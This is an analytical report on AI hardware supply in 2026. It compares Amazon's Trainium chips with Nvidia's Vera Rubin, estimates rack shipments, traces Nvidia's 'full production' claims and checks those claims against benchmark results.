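Amazon makes its own AI chips, called Trainium, and in December 2026 it presented new ones at the same conference where it opened Vera Rubin to customers. It also buys from Nvidia because many customers have written their software for Nvidia's GPUs, and it can rent out almost every AI chip it installs, whoever designed it. Trainium gives Amazon a cheaper product to sell and makes it less dependent on one supplier.

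### Three million GPUs, an unknown number of them Rubin

Amazon had plans for Vera Rubin before Nvidia's January list. In December 2025 it announced AWS AI Factories, in which the customer provides the building and power, and AWS installs and manages the equipment. Vera Rubin was among the chips on offer, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories*. For the January list, AWS provided only its name and a general statement from its chief executive, Matt Garman.

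On 16 March 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference, AWS announced that it would add more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs starting that year. The Stack's *Unsatisfied with AWS’s choice of 850+ EC2 instances types?* reports that Nvidia's executives described them in May as "Blackwell and Rubin GPUs". On 26 August the two companies announced 2 million more for 2027 and 2028. Amazon explained that demand had exceeded expectations since March.

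Neither announcement specifies how many of the GPUs will be Rubin. The first million includes Blackwell GPUs, and AWS set no date for completing it. The August plan covers "NVIDIA GPUs" of any kind, and by 2028 Nvidia will probably be selling a successor to Rubin. The totals may also include the smaller Nvidia GPUs that AWS rents out for graphics and lighter AI work. Amazon's Rubin purchases will therefore almost certainly be well below the 3 million maximum. The minimum is only 80 GPUs, the total in one unit of each Rubin product that AWS now sells.

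Both figures are also plans to deploy, which AWS can change more easily than a signed order. Even so, if all 2 million GPUs were Rubins, they would fill about 27,800 NVL72 racks and, by Nvidia's planning estimate, need 5 gigawatts of power. That is five times the lowest literal reading of Microsoft's plan for Fairwater.

Some of the GPUs may go into buildings that don't belong to Amazon, because the August total includes AI factories. The companies also plan to build AI factories for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs for classified work. Amazon's announcement doesn't make clear whether those GPUs count toward the 2 million.

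### What AWS put on sale

Nvidia left AWS off its July and November lists of partners with running Vera Rubin racks. But on 1 December AWS announced that two Rubin products were generally available, so it must have had working racks for some time before that.

The most likely explanation is that AWS tends to save its launches for re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. A year earlier, it released its GB300 racks and its own Trainium3 systems on the same day of the conference. AWS was also introducing a new generation of its own network cards with the Rubin machines, which may have taken extra time.

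UltraServer is AWS's name for several machines linked closely enough to work as one. The P7-VeraRubin UltraServer is Amazon's version of the NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs. The P7-Rubin instance has eight GPUs and requires less commitment from a customer, which suits the many models that don't need a whole rack. The computing ratios in the table below come from Buck. The GPU counts, memory ratios and regions come from AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), an automated summary of AWS's announcement.

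| | P7-VeraRubin UltraServer | P7-Rubin instance |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs | 72 | 8 |
| Earlier product used for comparison | P6e-GB300 UltraServer | P6-B300 instance |
| GPU computing speed | 2.3 times | 2.6 times |
| GPU memory speed | 2.4 times | 2 times |
| Suggested model size | Several trillion parameters | Up to about 1 trillion |
| First region | Northern Virginia | Oregon |

The two products' GPUs are about equally fast, even though the smaller product has the higher ratio. Without zero-skipping, Nvidia rates a GPU in a GB300 rack at 15 petaflops with four-bit numbers and a B300 GPU in an eight-GPU server at 13.5. Multiplying the first by 2.3 and the second by 2.6 gives about 35 petaflops in both cases, which is also the speed SemiAnalysis gave for a Rubin GPU without zero-skipping.

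AWS therefore seems to have disregarded the 50 petaflops in Nvidia's advertising. It had been just as cautious with Blackwell. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) compares the GB300 rack with its predecessor "without sparsity", meaning without skipping zeros, and *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025) does the same for the smaller machine.

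AWS says the UltraServer's GPUs read memory 2.4 times as fast as the GB300's. A GB300 GPU reads its memory at 8 TB per second, so the ratio implies 19.2 TB per second, the reduced figure on Nvidia's November product page. At the launch specification of 22 TB per second, AWS could have claimed 2.75 times. For the eight-GPU machines, AWS claims twice the B300's speed, which is only about 16 TB per second, so either those machines have slower memory or AWS rounded down.

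Garman gave different figures in his keynote, saying that the UltraServers were two and a half times as fast as the GB300 version at inference and nearly twice as fast at training (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). He was presumably describing complete jobs, whose speed also depends on memory, networks and software.

Amazon uses the same GPUs and NVLink as any other cloud, but it designs much of what connects them to the rest of the data center. Its Nitro cards handle networking and security, much as Nvidia's BlueField-4 does. Amazon says Nitro also prevents Amazon employees from reaching a customer's data and lets Amazon install updates while the machine keeps running.

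The new Nitro v7 card handles 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the last version. AWS gives each UltraServer up to 115.2 terabits per second to communicate with others, or one card's capacity per GPU. CoreWeave provides the same amount per GPU. The traffic runs over the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), Amazon's own network technology, which Garman says gives more consistent speeds when many customers share a network.

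According to AiSeek, customers can reserve either product through Capacity Blocks, in which they pay in advance to book GPUs for a fixed period from a set date. AWS also offers both products in its AI Factories. Access appears more open than at the GB300 launch a year earlier, when AWS told interested customers to contact a sales representative. But each product started in only one region, and customers still have to find a free slot. Neither Buck nor AiSeek mentions a price.

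Buck names only one user, Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other companies' computer systems and trains its own models to find faults. Julien Launay, who runs that work, wrote that Vera Rubin "will help us train and serve these models at greater scale". Because he used the future tense, it is unclear whether Datadog had moved any real work to the new machines by then.

### Amazon's alternative

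Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group, develops Trainium for both training and inference. The current generation, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025. It is a much smaller chip than Rubin, with half the memory and about a quarter of the memory bandwidth. Amazon partly compensates by connecting up to 144 of them in one UltraServer.

Both UltraServers have 20.7 TB of memory, but the Trainium3 machine can read it at about 700 TB per second, compared with almost 1,400 for the Rubin machine. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) gives the Trainium3 machine's top computing speed as 362 petaflops with eight-bit numbers, or about 2.5 petaflops per chip.

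Amazon plans to put the first Trainium4 UltraServers into production in the second half of 2027. AWS describes the chip only in multiples of Trainium3. Converted into ordinary units, they look like this:

| | Trainium3 | Rubin GPU | Trainium4, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed, TB per second | 4.9 | 19.2 | About 24.5 |
| Four-bit speed without zero-skipping, petaflops | About 2.5 | 35 | About 25 |

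The last row assumes that Trainium3 is no faster at four bits than at eight, as AWS's multiples suggest. On these figures, Trainium4 would closely match Rubin overall and be better at writing long answers, where memory speed matters most. But it would arrive about a year after the first Rubin racks, when Nvidia may be close to selling something newer.

When Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, it promised six times the four-bit speed and four times the memory speed of Trainium3, as Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* reported. A year later, it had raised those forecasts to ten and five times. Nvidia's figures for Rubin fell as production approached, so the Trainium4 figures may also change.

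Garman said in December 2025 that AWS had deployed more than a million Trainium chips of all generations and was selling them as fast as it could get them made. A year later, Amazon's business in its own chips had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That is about a seventh of AWS's annualised third-quarter sales. The figure covers Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, as well as AI chips.

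AWS names Anthropic, OpenAI, Databricks and Uber among Trainium's users. Anthropic is probably the largest. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and recorded a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on that investment in the third quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Amazon committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI, which agreed to use Trainium capacity. The objection to Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave therefore applies to Amazon too, because Amazon has helped finance two important customers for its own chips.

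Amazon also uses its own chips to run Bedrock, a service that sells access to other companies' AI models. Bedrock customers pay for tokens instead of renting a machine. Amazon said some of Bedrock was already running on Trainium3 the day the chip went on sale.

#### A faster chip for writing answers

At re:Invent in 2026, Amazon introduced a companion system called Trainium3SR, in which Trainium3 processes the prompt and a second chip generates the answer. The second chip keeps its data in SRAM, very fast memory on the chip itself, so the data travels almost no distance. Nvidia added its chip with Groq technology to the Vera Rubin family for much the same reason.

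*AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo, a new language model from Amazon, writes 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the added chip. Only selected customers could try the system in December. Amazon evidently wants to compete with Nvidia on speed as well as price, but Ergo also worked on Nvidia GPUs from the first day.

### Why Amazon sells both

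Most AI developers have built their programs on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on GPUs. Amazon's Trainium chips use different software. A developer who uses common tools may be able to switch with modest changes, but a lab that has written its own low-level code for speed has to rewrite and test that code. This takes engineers away from improving the lab's models, so switching to a cheaper chip can end up costing more.

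If AWS had no new Nvidia GPUs, such a customer could go to Microsoft or CoreWeave, and Amazon would lose more than the rent on the GPUs. Garman said that customers prefer to run GPUs in the same place as their data and other programs. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argued in October that AI work also increases customers' use of ordinary computing, storage and networks. A Rubin rack may therefore be worth buying even if Amazon makes less on it than on a Trainium rack.

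**Supply.** Jassy also said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, Amazon would install about 2.25 million chips a year. The August plan averages 1 million Nvidia GPUs a year, so if that pace held, somewhat more than half of Amazon's new AI chips could be Trainium. Nvidia's share of the computing power would be much larger than its share of the chips, because one Rubin does the work of several Trainium3 chips.

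When Amazon can find a customer for every chip, buying fewer from Nvidia would mostly mean selling less. At the end of September, AWS had $578 billion in signed business that it had not yet delivered. Making its own Trainium chips gives Amazon a second source, but not a fully independent one, because Trainium and Rubin both need advanced factories and the same scarce kind of memory. Nvidia has had trouble getting Rubin's memory to its target speed, which shows how tight that market is.

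Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, a SemiAnalysis review of the conference, point to the "huge markups" that Amazon's competitors charge. Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70 percent, so its products cost less than 30 cents to make per dollar of sales. Amazon avoids much of that markup on Trainium and can divide the saving between lower rents and higher profits.

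Amazon says Anthropic and several smaller companies cut their training costs by up to 50 percent with Trainium, "compared to alternatives". It also claims that Trainium and Graviton customers together saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported. Both figures are Amazon's own estimates, and the second depends on what customers would otherwise have paid. But large AI companies track their costs closely and would be unlikely to keep renting Trainium if it didn't save them money.

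Amazon has its own reasons to save money on chips. It expects to spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and its investments exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September, according to Amazon (2026).

I think it is plausible that Trainium helped Amazon negotiate with Nvidia, though this is an inference from ordinary business logic. A buyer with a working alternative can refuse a bad offer, and Amazon has one at a very large scale. Assuming a price of $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack, 2 million GPUs would cost $100 billion, so a 5 percent discount would be worth $5 billion. There is no public evidence that Nvidia gave Amazon a discount because of Trainium, and neither company would want to disclose one.

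Microsoft also keeps buying Rubin, even though it forecasts that its own Maia 300 chip will produce more output per watt than GPU systems. This suggests that efficiency alone doesn't determine which chips it buys, and that software and supply limit Microsoft too.

### Nvidia's link in Amazon's racks

Amazon also plans to use more Nvidia technology in its own hardware. In December 2025 AWS said that Trainium4 would support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's fast connection that other companies can use in their chips. AWS also wants to use it in future Graviton processors and Nitro cards.

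Linking many chips inside one rack is among the hardest parts of building a system like the NVL72, and NVLink is a proven way to do it. With NVLink Fusion, Amazon could spend more of its effort on the chip. Amazon also says that Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs could then share a rack design. AWS might be able to prepare a data hall and choose the chips later, depending on what customers order and what suppliers deliver.

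The connection moves data but doesn't translate software, so it won't make CUDA programs run on Trainium. A customer could perhaps use both kinds of chip in one job, for example by reading prompts on one and writing answers on the other. AWS has not shown such a system working.

In August, Amazon added that Annapurna would work with Nvidia's custom memory technology, which could give Trainium faster memory that uses less power. Nvidia can therefore expect to earn something even when it loses a GPU sale to Amazon's chips. If Trainium4 needs Nvidia's connection and later generations need its memory technology, Nvidia will also have some influence over the cost and timing of chips that Amazon intended as an alternative to Nvidia's.

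Nvidia also depends on Amazon. It was among the AWS customers that signed new agreements in the third quarter of 2026, and AWS is bringing Nvidia's Vera CPU into its data centers even though the chip competes with Graviton.

### Will Trainium replace Nvidia's GPUs?

The case that Amazon's own chips can compete with Nvidia's has become stronger. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 now delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public test of how fast and cheaply hardware runs AI models. Customers' spending commitments for Trainium and Graviton were more than 20 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Amazon also intends to start selling Trainium to other data center owners around the end of 2027, which would put it in direct competition with Nvidia, one of its main suppliers.

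The software barrier may also get lower. A company that rents GPUs has to care which chip it uses, but one that buys tokens on Bedrock usually doesn't, so AWS can run the model on whichever chip is cheapest. Bedrock's token volume grew almost seventeenfold in a year. If more AI use moves to services like this, CUDA will protect Nvidia less, because AWS would need to adapt each popular model to Trainium only once to serve thousands of customers.

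But Rubin replaces GB300. AWS says the new UltraServer has 2.3 times the computing speed, so if AWS charges less than 2.3 times as much, customers would get more computing per dollar than with GB300. That would shrink Trainium3's advantage and might reverse it. Without rental prices for the P7 machines, outsiders can't tell which is cheaper today.

Amazon's orders are the best argument in Nvidia's favor. AWS added 2 million GPUs to its plans five months after announcing the first million, and it knew its own chips' costs and Trainium4's progress better than anyone else. It would not have added them if it had expected Trainium to take over most of the work by 2028.

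Nvidia's share of Amazon's AI chips may still shrink despite these orders. If the first million GPUs arrive mostly within a year, then 2 million over the following two years is about the same annual number. Jassy expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would almost double it. Nvidia's annual unit sales to Amazon could stay level during that time, with Trainium supplying much of the growth. This might not hurt Nvidia for a while, since newer GPUs do more work and tend to cost more. The first million has no published delivery schedule, so annual unit sales could rise or fall instead.

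So far Amazon has used Trainium mainly to grow faster than Nvidia's deliveries alone would allow. Whether Trainium can replace Nvidia's chips will become clearer when AWS has more chips than its customers need. AWS could then lower Trainium prices to fill those machines first and put off buying GPUs, because nothing in the August announcement commits it to buying a set number in any particular year.

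## Were the chips in "full production", and who received them first?

Factories were making Rubin chips in January 2026, but Nvidia had no finished machines to deliver, so "full production" was a defensible description of the chips but not of the machines Microsoft, CoreWeave and Amazon were waiting for. Customers got their first samples in late February and their first production racks in August. By late October Nvidia had sold about $20 billion of Vera Rubin equipment, enough for perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 racks.

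### What the phrase could mean in January

At CES, Huang said that all six chips were back from Nvidia's manufacturing partners, which is the point where testing starts. He also made the separate claim that the platform was in full production, which sounds like factories working at capacity.

Both can be true because a rack takes a long time to build. A factory first spends months making the silicon. Another company packages it with memory, and others build the boards, fill the trays, assemble the rack and test it. The rack can't ship until all its parts arrive. A GPU that entered production in January could easily not be in a working rack until the summer.

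In 2025, when Nvidia's previous-generation GB300 was in full production, factories were making about 1,000 racks a week, according to Particle.news' *NVIDIA Says Rubin Is in Fab, Eyes H2 2026 Volume*. By that measure, Vera Rubin was far from full production in January.

The same article reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, was already fabricating Rubin chips and that Nvidia was aiming for volume production in the second half of 2026. In January Huang said customers would deploy the chips in the second half of 2026, so he was confirming the existing schedule rather than bringing it forward.

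WIRED quoted an analyst, Austin Lyons, who similarly read the announcement as reassurance to investors after rumours of delay. Investors had some reason to worry, because in 2024 Nvidia had to correct a design flaw in Blackwell that made too many chips defective, and reports of overheating racks followed.

### How the wording changed

Nvidia used the phrase again several times that year, and not always for a later stage:

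| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's wording | What customers had |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | "in full production" | No samples |
| 31 May | "ramping into full production" | Samples and a few test racks |
| 21 July | "production is ramping up" | Racks running at several clouds |
| 26 August | Both "now in full production" and "ramping into full production" | The first production racks |
| 17 November | "has shipped" | About $20 billion of equipment sold |

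Nvidia announced in January that Vera Rubin was already in full production, then in May that it was ramping into full production, which was in effect a step back. The headline of GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* ended with the word "again".

In its May announcement, Nvidia (2026) wrote that server makers including Dell, HPE, Foxconn and Wistron were "in full-scale production". At the end, it said production shipments would begin in the fall. The two statements are consistent because server makers can build trays and racks for months before shipping the first one for paid work, but a customer who read only the headline could have expected machines in June.

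The August results are also inconsistent. Huang described Vera Rubin as "now in full production", but Nvidia (2026) wrote in the list of highlights that the platform was still ramping into it. The highlights are probably closer to the truth, because Tom's Hardware dates the first racks Nvidia shipped for revenue to that same month.

Nvidia's accounts contain some indirect evidence that factories were busy before then. Its inventories grew by $5.8 billion between late April and late July, to $31.6 billion. At its gross margin of 75 percent, $20 billion of sales would cost about $5 billion to produce. Nvidia could therefore have been stocking parts for about as much Vera Rubin equipment as it sold the following quarter. But the inventory figure covers every product, and some of the increase was surely for Blackwell.

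August was also slightly earlier than the fall date Nvidia had given in May. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks took. That month probably runs from the delivery of a production rack to its first paid work. It can't include the early testing, because Microsoft took five months to get from its first lab rack to its first production systems.

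### Reports of delay

The main delay rumour in the summer of 2026 was that a different rack, Kyber, would slip from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia has designed this larger rack for Rubin Ultra, the GPU it plans to release after Rubin. The version for that generation is called NVL144, which is also an old name for the NVL72.

Huang responded in July by promising "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, and Nvidia said its roadmap was intact. Shilov (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang didn't address the Kyber rumour. Kerravala reports that in November Nvidia still had Vera Rubin Ultra scheduled for 2027. But the GPU could arrive on time in another rack while Kyber came later. Either way, the rumour gives no reason to think that the NVL72 was late.

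The suppliers' trouble with memory speed was a more direct problem for the NVL72. Nvidia may have lowered the specification so that it could ship on time with slower memory instead of waiting for faster parts, though it hasn't explained the change. The first production racks shipped in August, so buyers evidently got slower memory without a long delay.

Cost may be the next difficulty. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter that ends in January 2027. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) mentions memory costs and the growing complexity of complete racks among the questions facing Nvidia and its customers. Rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its next fiscal year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov,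 2026). A cloud company that takes most of its racks in 2027 might therefore pay more for each than the first buyers did.

### The first $20 billion

On 26 August Kress forecast that Vera Rubin would provide about 20 percent of data center revenue in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia expected total revenue of $108 billion, most of it from data centers, so Vera Rubin's share would be roughly $20 billion. She also said Nvidia already had purchase orders from "every major hyperscaler, AI cloud, and system OEM" (server maker). That is much firmer than anything in the January release, so Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave had presumably all placed orders by then.

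Nvidia sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin equipment, Shilov reports, which matched the forecast. That was a little under 19 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported. Nvidia's reported total revenue of $115.8 billion beat the forecast by almost $8 billion, but Vera Rubin sales hardly beat theirs, so nearly all of the surplus came from other products. That would make sense if Nvidia could sell every Vera Rubin system it could build, though the published figures are too rounded to prove it.

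Ten months after Vera Rubin's launch, more than 80 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue still came from Blackwell, networking and other products. Nvidia nevertheless called Rubin's the fastest product ramp in its history.

#### How many racks is that?

Blackwood notes that Nvidia gave no shipment numbers or average selling price, so any estimate has to start from an assumption. HSBC estimated in 2024 that the first Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, would sell for about $3 million. A Vera Rubin rack has faster chips and more expensive memory, so it probably sells for more.

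| Assumed revenue per rack | Racks | Rubin GPUs | Superchips | Racks per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 6,667 | 480,000 | 240,000 | 513 |
| $4 million | 5,000 | 360,000 | 180,000 | 385 |
| $5 million | 4,000 | 288,000 | 144,000 | 308 |
| $6 million | 3,333 | 240,000 | 120,000 | 256 |

The table counts all $20 billion as revenue from NVL72 racks, which overstates the number of racks. The Vera Rubin name also covers Nvidia's other racks and separately sold CPUs, and the company hasn't published how the revenue divides among them. If a fifth came from products other than the NVL72, the remaining $16 billion would pay for 3,200 racks at $5 million each.

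Another error may make the estimate too low. Server makers buy Nvidia's parts, add their own and charge for assembly, so Nvidia may receive less for a rack than the cloud company pays, and the same revenue would then represent more racks. The two errors partly cancel out, and a range of 3,200 to 5,000 racks seems reasonable.

As a rough check, the supply-chain estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 Rubin GPUs for the last quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about 3,500 to 4,200 racks, which is within the range. But shipments should have been higher in that slightly later period, which suggests that the true number for August to October was towards the lower end.

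Even that may overstate what was working in data centers by the end of October, because Nvidia can probably record a sale of parts to a server maker before anyone has assembled the rack, let alone connected it to power and coolant.

Over the quarter's 13 weeks, 3,200 to 5,000 racks averages about 250 to 385 a week. The GB300 rate of 1,000 a week was about three to four times as high. Vera Rubin output must have risen during the quarter, since the first production racks shipped only in August, and the weekly rate could have been well above the average by October. But on these assumptions, Vera Rubin's average output in the quarter after Huang announced full production for the second time was still below the GB300's full-production rate.

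#### Compared with Microsoft's figure

On the lowest literal reading, Microsoft's plan called for 200,000 Superchips, or about 5,560 racks. Nvidia probably sold fewer than that to all customers combined in the first quarter of shipments. If Microsoft received a fifth of the racks sold, it would have 640 to 1,000 racks, or 23,000 to 36,000 Superchips, which is 12 to 18 percent of the 200,000. Even on the most modest reading of the plan, 100,000 GPUs in 1,389 racks, Microsoft would have taken 28 to 43 percent of everything Nvidia sold that quarter.

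Supply was still growing in November. ASUS, one of the server makers, planned to ship more NVL72 racks in the last quarter of the year but gave no target, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026). Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January, but that quarter has 14 weeks, so weekly sales would rise by only about 4 percent. Vera Rubin sales could grow much faster than that if they take factory capacity and orders from Blackwell.

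### The other five clouds

In January, Nvidia listed eight early cloud providers. Five of them have been less prominent so far: Google Cloud, Oracle, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale.

**Google Cloud** had the earliest known outside user of any cloud on the list, a startup called Ineffable Intelligence. It builds systems that learn by trial and error in simulated environments instead of from a fixed collection of text. These systems must keep generating new experience, learning from it and sending the updated model back into the simulation, which puts heavy demands on the connections between GPUs. In July, the startup was testing what cofounder Lasse Espeholt called "infra", meaning the underlying systems, a stage before training a finished model on the machines.

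Google designed its A5X instances for far larger customers too. According to Nvidia, Google's Virgo network can connect tens of thousands of Rubin GPUs at one site and nearly a million across several. These figures are design limits, and neither company has said how many GPUs are installed. Google's general release was due in November, and Nvidia listed it among the announcements in its results on the 17th.

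**Oracle** was the first of the four big American clouds on the list to announce general availability, on 27 October, five weeks before Amazon. It is much smaller than the other three. It offered the NVL72 and also Vera CPUs without Rubin GPUs.

A news report on 22 July did not name Nebius among the clouds with "racks running", but Nvidia added Nebius to its list soon after the company's first rack arrived in Finland. One newly delivered rack may have been enough to put Nebius on the same list as Microsoft. Nvidia wrote that Nebius would install many more racks in Europe and the United States, but gave no date for opening them to customers.

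The evidence is least clear for **Lambda and Nscale**. In May Nvidia named Lambda as an early adopter of its new optical network switches, and both companies as adopters of its confidential computing. In November it said Nscale was also building with Vera CPUs. The companies could do all of this without running a Rubin GPU, and neither appeared among the clouds with running racks in July, August or November.

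They may still have had some. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a reprint of the November release, shows that Nvidia put "including" before the five names, so the list was not complete. It also left out Amazon, which was about to open its service. Nvidia may leave out a cloud because the cloud has no racks or because it wants to make its own announcement.

### Who was first?

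Which cloud was first depends on the stage. The table shows the earliest public date for each cloud, and "unknown" means the company may have had an earlier date that it didn't publicise.

| Cloud | First running system | Preview or first known outside user | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | By 13 March, in a lab | Preview by 19 November | Not announced by 5 December |
| CoreWeave | By 1 June | Cognition, early September | "Available" by 1 October, terms unclear |
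| Google Cloud | By 21 July | Ineffable Intelligence, by 21 July | Announced by 17 November |
| Oracle | By 22 July | Unknown | Announced 27 October |
| Nebius | July | Unknown | Unknown |
| AWS | Unknown | Unknown | 1 December |
| Lambda | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nscale | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first column suggests that Nvidia did not simply serve its largest customers first. The five clouds known to have test systems by the end of July were three hyperscalers and two much smaller AI clouds. Spreading early racks across partners makes sense for Nvidia because each has different software, networks and buildings, and will find different faults. Nvidia was also about to sell thousands of racks, so providing one early as a favour would cost it relatively little.

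The table can't show how Nvidia divided thousands of racks among its customers. Microsoft might have received ten times as many as Oracle by November, or fewer. Kress's statement about purchase orders gives no quantities and doesn't reveal who ordered first. An early date also doesn't show that Nvidia favoured a customer, because a cloud company with a finished building and spare power can accept racks that a competitor would have to leave in a warehouse.

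General availability dates are an even less reliable guide to supply. Amazon probably waited for its conference, and another cloud may open a public service late because one very large customer takes all the early racks. If Microsoft's first systems went to OpenAI, for instance, Azure could have had more Rubin GPUs running than Oracle and still reached general availability last.

Several buyers outside the table compete for the same racks. In its November results, Nvidia wrote that Meta planned to expand its use of Vera Rubin and that racks would soon come online at Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. Nvidia had also given Anthropic more access to Blackwell and Vera Rubin capacity "through cloud providers", which it did not name. Anthropic may therefore already be using some of the racks at these eight clouds, and an ordinary customer who asks for one could be unable to get it.

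## Do the installed systems perform as buyers were told?

Vera Rubin is clearly faster than Blackwell, but the published gains range from 1.4 times to 30 times, depending on the test. Training gains are at the bottom of that range and fall short of what Nvidia promised in January. The largest gains are for AI services that must answer each user very quickly, and most of those figures come from Nvidia or CoreWeave.

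### The three January claims

In its launch release, Nvidia promised "up to" ten times lower cost per token than "the NVIDIA Blackwell platform". It also said Rubin could train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs. Its third claim was that Rubin has five times Blackwell's computing power when running AI models, a figure Wccftech put in a headline.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model that appears in several benchmarks, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). If training such a model takes equally long with a quarter of the GPUs, each Rubin GPU does the work of four Blackwell GPUs.

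The release doesn't say which Blackwell rack it means, the GB200 or the newer GB300. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. In July Nvidia named the GB200 as the baseline for its claim of one-tenth the cost per token.

The fivefold claim also depends on zero-skipping. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 petaflops with it, five times the GB200 GPU's rating of 10 petaflops without it. Rubin's version keeps two of every four intermediate values while the model runs and discards the others. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) point out that Nvidia has published no data on how much this reduces accuracy. They see an advantage over Nvidia's earlier method, which required developers to retrain their models and which they say nobody used. Without zero-skipping,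 Rubin is rated at 35 petaflops. That is 3.5 times the GB200's rating and 2.3 times the GB300's, and AWS advertises the 2.3 figure.

### CoreWeave's tenfold result

For its July measurements, CoreWeave ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin rack and on a GB200 NVL72. It reported that the Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt at the same response speed.

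Both racks used four-bit numbers (NVFP4) and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo software. CoreWeave also turned on the main techniques for speeding up such models. It spread the experts over many GPUs, used some GPUs to process prompts and others to generate answers, and had the model predict several tokens ahead. But its written account omits the software versions and the response speed.

Ibarra and colleagues report that the tenfold gap occurs at about 150 tokens per second for each user, which they say is around 50 percent faster than the "fast mode" of today's leading models. Each request in the test was a single exchange with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The rack was an engineering sample from Dell with no network to other racks, so the results are weak evidence of how a large production cluster would perform.

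The baseline was a GB200 running software from 2025. SiliconANGLE reported that CoreWeave's optimisations had raised the GB200's output per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. Comparing both machines early in their lives is a fair way to measure how much the hardware has improved, but someone choosing between them in 2026 would run current software on either.

Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin figures, which they had not verified, with their own July measurements of the GB300. Rubin performed close to twice as well at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, about 4 times as well at 200, and 5.4 times as well at 300, though the GB300 could barely run at that last speed. For a service running at ordinary speeds, twofold is a much better estimate of the gain than tenfold.

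Some of the test conditions probably lowered Rubin's results. DeepSeek-R1 is small by current standards, so it makes less use of Rubin's larger and faster memory than a model with several trillion parameters would. Rubin's software was also new. Programmers could reuse low-level code written for Blackwell, unlike in the previous change of generation, but they still had to tune it for Rubin.

### Training falls short of fourfold

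MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. The November 2026 round was the first to include Vera Rubin. Nvidia (2026) reports that Vera Rubin's performance per GPU was 2 times the GB300's on DeepSeek-V3 and between 1.4 and 1.6 times the GB300's on the other six tests, which included two smaller language models, an image generator and a recommendation system.

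Training DeepSeek-V3 took 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs and 8.03 minutes on the same number of GB300 GPUs. A smaller run allows an almost direct check of the January claim. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that training took 16 minutes on 256 Rubin GPUs, so a quarter as many GPUs took about twice as long as the GB300s. To match the GB300 time, Rubin would need about half as many GPUs.

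Rubin still falls short of a fourfold gain when compared with the older GB200. If DeepSeek-V3 gets the GB300's best-case speedup of 1.6 times over the GB200, and Rubin is 1.94 times as fast as the GB300, then Rubin is 3.1 times as fast as the GB200. Nvidia may still reach fourfold with better software or on much larger models, where GPUs spend more of their time communicating. It has already rerun three of the smaller tests with newer software and got faster times, but MLCommons has not verified them.

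A four-minute test also leaves out much of what makes real training difficult, such as hardware failures over several weeks. Rubin kept about 97 percent of its efficiency when Nvidia went from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, which is a good result, but 1,024 GPUs fill only about 14 racks. The largest systems in the round each had 10,240 Blackwell GPUs.

Azure and CoreWeave both took part, but Koparkar doesn't say whether either submitted results from Rubin. Amazon isn't on her list of participants.

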